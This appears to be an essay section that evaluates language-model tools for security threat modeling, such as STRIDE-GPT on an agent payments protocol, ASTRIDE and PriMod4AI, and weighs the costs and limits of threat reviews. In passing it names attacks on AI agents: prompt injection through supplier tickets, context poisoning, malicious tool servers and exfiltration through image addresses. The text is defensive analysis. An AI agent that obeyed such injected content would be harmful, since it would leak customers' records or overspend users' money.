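A language model can draft a threat list from a written system description in minutes. Elsharef, Zeng and Gu described an early attempt in *Facilitating Threat Modeling by Leveraging Large Language Models*, presented at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2024. They gave Llama 2 twelve design documents and asked six questions about each. Some questions were about the design, such as which components it contained, and others were about its weaknesses. Two people rated the 72 answers independently, then agreed on final ratings, and accepted more than 75 per cent.

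Giving Llama 2 retrieved passages cut its average answer from 253 words to 74 and made the answers more specific. It still made mistakes, such as expanding "MTK" as "Migration Trust Anchors" when the document used it for "Migration Transport Key", then building an explanation on the error. The study measured whether people found the answers acceptable, not how many threats the model would have found without being asked the right question. Llama 2 is now far behind current models, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

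Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, made a more demanding comparison using Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The user or agent signs a digital authorisation for each purchase, but an attacker may be able to influence its contents beforehand. The researchers used MAESTRO to catalogue 48 threats. They then tested STRIDE-GPT, a tool that uses a language model to write STRIDE threat lists, to see how many of the 48 it would find.

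The researchers ran STRIDE-GPT once for each of five ways to deploy the protocol, using GPT-5.3. The protocol descriptions given to each run differed only in the section on deployment. The researchers left out MAESTRO's vocabulary and anything that would reveal the catalogue's threats. The five runs produced 124 threats.

A different model, GPT-5.5, compared the two lists. It took one catalogue threat at a time, looked through all 124 generated ones, and chose one of three labels:

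- **Full** meant that one or more generated threats covered the affected part, the failure, the harm and the relevant deployment conditions.
- **Partial** meant that they covered the main failure and its effect but missed or generalised a detail specific to the protocol.
- **None** meant that nobody could derive the catalogue threat from the generated ones.

The researchers checked all 32 full and partial matches and downgraded one from full to partial. The final results were:

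| Family of threats | Example from the catalogue | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic manipulation | A merchant uses catalogue text to get a higher spending limit | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Authority spoofing | An attacker signs with a stolen key | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Supply chain and trust | An attacker supplies a malicious tool server | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| State binding | Someone reuses an old authorisation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
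| Accountability | A marketplace hides which merchant was responsible | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **19** | **13** | **16** |

STRIDE-GPT covered 67 per cent of the threats in the catalogue at least partly and 40 per cent fully. It did well on stolen or confused authority and worst on accountability, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. It missed four of the ten threats in the semantic manipulation family, which is the closest to the supplier's ticket.

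Two outside annotators examined the 16 threats labelled "none". They agreed on 15 and settled the last after discussion, concluding that all 16 were valid threats and that none duplicated a matched one. They were not asked to search the generated list for matches that GPT-5.5 had missed, so some of the "none" labels may be wrong, in which case the true coverage is higher than 67 per cent.

Other features of the test could have raised the score. The catalogue and the tool's input used the same definitions of the protocol's stages and security properties. Aviv and colleagues also note that they ran the tool only once per deployment, so they can't tell how much its output varies. GPT-5.3 did not grade its own output, but the model that did is also from OpenAI and may share some of its blind spots.

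The comparison also can't show that MAESTRO is better than STRIDE, or that people are better than models, because the two lists differ in method, author and time spent. The researchers put far more effort into their catalogue than went into the five automated runs. For a company considering STRIDE-GPT, the practical result is that a quick draft contained a large part of a careful team's list but lacked 16 valid threats.

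### Other tools and their evidence

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) uses several models that can interpret images to list possible threats from a diagram of an agent's architecture, and another model to combine the lists. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls.

ASTRIDE may work well, but this evaluation can't establish that. The researchers call the tool accurate, but they report neither precision nor recall and don't compare it with human reviewers. Their evidence is that the models' errors fell during training and that the models named more threats afterwards. On one diagram, a model that had found only prompt injection before training also found context poisoning and unsafe tool calls afterwards. The researchers used about 1,200 software-generated examples, two-thirds for training and the rest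 for validation and testing. Errors stayed higher on examples outside the training set, and the researchers acknowledge that this suggests overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely.

Grofsky (2025) compared more than 8,000 threats from a tool called AegisShield with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. He reports a statistically significant similarity in meaning between the two sets, based on a mathematical measure of how close two texts are. Similar text is a weak test of a threat list because threats described in nearly the same words can need different controls, as with "a supplier can make the assistant email a record" and "an employee can make the assistant email a record".

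Savaliya, Aufschläger and colleagues (2026) tested *PriMod4AI*, a tool for finding privacy threats rather than security threats, on a face-recognition login and a self-driving car. The tool gives a language model descriptions of known privacy threats and prompts it to identify which apply to each data flow. The researchers had no expert list for comparison, so they used PILLAR, another tool built on a language model. An analyst removed irrelevant combinations of data flow and threat category from PILLAR's results, and PriMod4AI identified between 78 and 85 per cent of the rest.

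PriMod4AI was also tested with two different models, which agreed on whether a threat was present 78 per cent of the time for the login and 72 per cent for the car. But the method for matching threats was generous. Two names could count as the same threat if they shared slightly more than a fifth of their words, so "data poisoning" and "data leakage" would match.

For the login, Savaliya and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. When two raters give yes-or-no answers and agree on 78 per cent of a single set of items, kappa can't exceed about 0.58. The reported figure is therefore either an error or an average over several sets. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the threats were real, since both models read the same descriptions of known threats.

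### Is it circular to measure against a known list?

Most of these evaluations score methods on finding threats that are already documented. A method that found an important new threat would get no credit, and the finding could lower its precision score. The problem is worse when the method and the test draw on the same material. ThreatFinderAI takes threats from one OWASP project, and its evaluators graded it against another. PriMod4AI and PILLAR start from the same framework of seven privacy categories.

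The payments study avoided the most obvious circularity by keeping the catalogue out of STRIDE-GPT's input and by not using the MAESTRO project's own tool. But the same researchers wrote the catalogue and set up the comparison. They counted a generated threat as new only if it matched nothing in the catalogue, and all 124 matched something. The catalogue may have been thorough, or some of its entries may have been broad enough to match almost anything.

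Known lists are still useful for finding a method's gaps, such as a well-known and relevant threat that it misses. Finding every threat on the list is weaker evidence that the method works well, because it might only have reproduced the list. A company can therefore learn more from the results for supply chain and excessive agency than it would from a high coverage score.

A better test would use an attack that was still unpublished at the time of the review. For example, a researcher could take a product's design from before a newly disclosed attack, remove the product's name, and ask several groups to review it. If a language model took part, the attack would have to be newer than the model's training data, which might otherwise contain the answer.

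Two groups can also estimate how many threats they both missed by comparing their lists. Suppose group A finds 12 threats, group B finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. Group B found half of group A's threats. If it also found half of all the threats, the total is 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20. The groups found 16 between them, so they both missed about four. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

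The estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that each threat is equally easy to find. In practice, both groups will find the obvious threats and miss the difficult ones, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The method is a particularly poor choice for two runs of the same language model, because both runs could produce the same list.

### What automation gains and loses

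Automation's clearest advantage is that it makes a broad first search easy. A model can go through 27 data flows without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, and it may suggest attacks that nobody in the room has heard of. This helps a small company with no security specialist, which might otherwise have no review at all.

The time saved is smaller than it seems because someone still has to check the output. At five minutes each, STRIDE-GPT's 124 threats would take more than ten hours. A Microsoft prototype that predated language models had a similar problem. According to Scandariato and colleagues, it generated a very long list of threats that users had to prune. The tool that replaced it at the time only showed which STRIDE categories applied to each element.

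A model also depends on the description it receives. The help-desk reviewers asked the owner of the ticket system and learned that tickets come from outsiders. If the description had left that out, a model might have treated tickets as internal text and produced a plausible list that didn't fit the actual system. People can make this mistake too, but an employee who deals with suppliers has a chance to notice it.

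A model can't decide what the company is willing to lose. It can suggest blocking email to suppliers, but it has no authority to make employees send supplier updates themselves. A manager who accepts a model's severity scores without discussing them is still deciding what the company is willing to lose, probably without realising it.

The help-desk team could reduce these losses by writing its own scenarios first and using the model's list only to look for gaps, as with the threat library. The team would add a threat from the model to its own list only after a reviewer had traced it through the design. It should also check where the tool sends the description, which details the assistant's weaknesses.

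### Cost, reviewers and false assurance

A manual review can take many hours and still save money. Elsharef and colleagues cite earlier work in which one threat model took 45 hours in the best case. Suppose the help-desk review takes 50 hours, including preparation, and each hour costs the company $80, for a total of $4,000. If a theft of customer records would cost $200,000, the review pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a theft by at least two percentage points.

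The resulting controls can cost more than the review. Employees will spend half an hour a day sending the supplier emails that the assistant no longer sends, or 125 hours over 250 working days. At the same hourly rate, that adds $10,000 a year. The chance of a theft would have to fall by seven percentage points to cover the first year's total cost. The expense could easily be worthwhile for an assistant that reads outsiders' text and can open customer records, but it would be hard to justify for one that only searches the lunch menu. A company that can't review everything should start with agents that combine untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out.

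Another objection is that the result depends on who takes part. A reviewer who has seen an attack like EchoLeak will ask about image addresses, which another reviewer may never consider. Experiments on scenario writing have found that group size and preparation affect quality, which supports the objection but also suggests a remedy. A company can choose participants with different knowledge and have them prepare alone. For its most dangerous systems, it can also bring in a second group and compare the two groups' lists.

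Reviewers may agree more easily about severity than about which threats exist. Aviv and colleagues asked eight people to score 15 threats each from the payments catalogue, using a detailed set of rules. Their scores fell in the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases, or 92.5 per cent. However, the bands are wide, and the raters did not have to identify the threats themselves.

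Small differences between raters can also change a threat's severity band when its score is near a boundary. The score averages a technical severity rating with a total for ten agent features, such as tool use, and multiplies the result by 0.97. One threat with ratings of 8.3 and 6.5 scored 7.2, which is in the "high" band. If a rater had marked one of the ten features half a point lower, the threat would have scored 6.9, which is "medium". Reviewers should therefore keep the reasons for a score as well as the band, especially if the band determines who has to act.

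The most serious objection is that a review can make people feel safer than they are. A manager may read a report with five findings, see that the team has fixed four and accepted the risk of the fifth, and conclude that the assistant is safe. If reviews miss many threats, that conclusion is wrong. If the manager then gives the assistant more access, the company could be worse off than if it had done no review.

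Reviewers can reduce this risk by recording which scenarios they traced, which they left out and what they assumed. But a manager might read only the summary, so the person who approves the launch should have to sign the list of untraced scenarios as well as the accepted risks.

Tests can also reveal faults that a review missed. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that checks code and settings, compares the rules that different agents follow, and runs simulated attacks. In their own test system, it detected planted threats in 14 of 18 cases, and each of the three techniques found at least one threat that the other two missed.

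The best protection against a missed threat is a control that works even if nobody predicted the threat, such as the email tool's restriction to employees' own mailboxes. Reviewers can miss many ways into a system and still prevent the harm if they find and block a step that all of those ways share.
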